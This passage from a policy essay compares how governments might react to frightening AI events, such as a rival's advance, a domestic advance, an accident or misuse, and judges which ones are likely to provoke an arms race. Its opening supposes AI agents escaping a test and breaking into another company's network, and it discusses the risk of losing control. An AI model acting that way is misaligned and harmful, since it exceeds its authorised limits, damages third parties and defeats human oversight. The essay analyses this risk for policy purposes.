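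An accident may also start a race by showing what the technology can do, as when agents escape a test and break into another company's network. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would voluntarily pause when a test found such abilities, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities." They fear that officials might accept more than a 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

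Some people argue that the danger is itself a reason to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the lead to make AI safe, and they doubt both. The second doubt is more serious, because President Trump has treated America's lead as something to protect by refusing to slow down.

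A rival might also respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centers to deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are skeptical, because a cyberattack might not work and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers could start a war.

The argument from power is strongest for a foreign government watching the accident. It sees an ability it lacks and does not suffer the political consequences. The country where the accident happened sees the same power, but it also has to deal with injured parties, angry legislators and proof that its own developers were not fully in control. An accident is therefore likely to lead to some restraint at home and some rushing abroad. If people at home then notice that other countries are rushing, that becomes an argument against restraint.

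### Four types of event

The differences do not apply equally to every frightening AI event. The table gives the reaction that each one predicts for four types.

| Difference from 1957 | Rival's leap | Domestic leap | Accident at home | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose success or failure it is | An effort to catch up | Little new reason to race | Blame and inquiries | A hunt for the attacker |
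| What building faster would do | Catching up despite the added risk | Calls for safeguards first | Calls for a pause | Better defenses, and limits on what attackers can use |
| Private ownership | Lighter rules for domestic companies | Controls on one company | Lawsuits, while competitors try to overtake | Restrictions on customers |
| Spending already under way | Faster work, with less need for new agencies | Development continues | Short pauses | Development continues |
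| Difficulty of checking | Exaggerated estimates of the rival | Fewer errors, if outsiders can test the model | Arguments over the cause | A risk of blaming a foreign government |

A sudden advance by a rival is the type of frightening AI event most likely to cause racing. All the pressures of 1957 would return, and observers would find it harder to tell whether the rival was really ahead. Haste would also be more dangerous than in 1957, which would be a strong but probably unpopular argument against racing.

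When an AI advance happens at home, the government has more reason to control the new ability than to duplicate it, as the brief export controls on Anthropic's models showed. Foreign governments see the same event as a rival's advance, so any racing will probably start abroad.

An accident at home offers the best chance of restraint, though the chance shrinks if a rival is close behind. That chance may come more than once. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents could become persistent, and argues that the value of AI depends on what is left after subtracting the harm they cause. A government that accepted this would treat preventing accidents as part of winning the race. But the public might get used to accidents, and each one would then affect policy less than the last.

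Misuse is the type of event rivals can most easily agree on, because no government wants terrorists to have powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and making AI companies block malicious use. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar proposals from an exercise on biological threats, including disease surveillance, early warning and closer monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous abilities. These measures could be expensive and intrusive, but they do not require anyone to build more powerful AI sooner. If investigators traced an attack to a foreign government, however, the public would probably treat it as a rival's leap.
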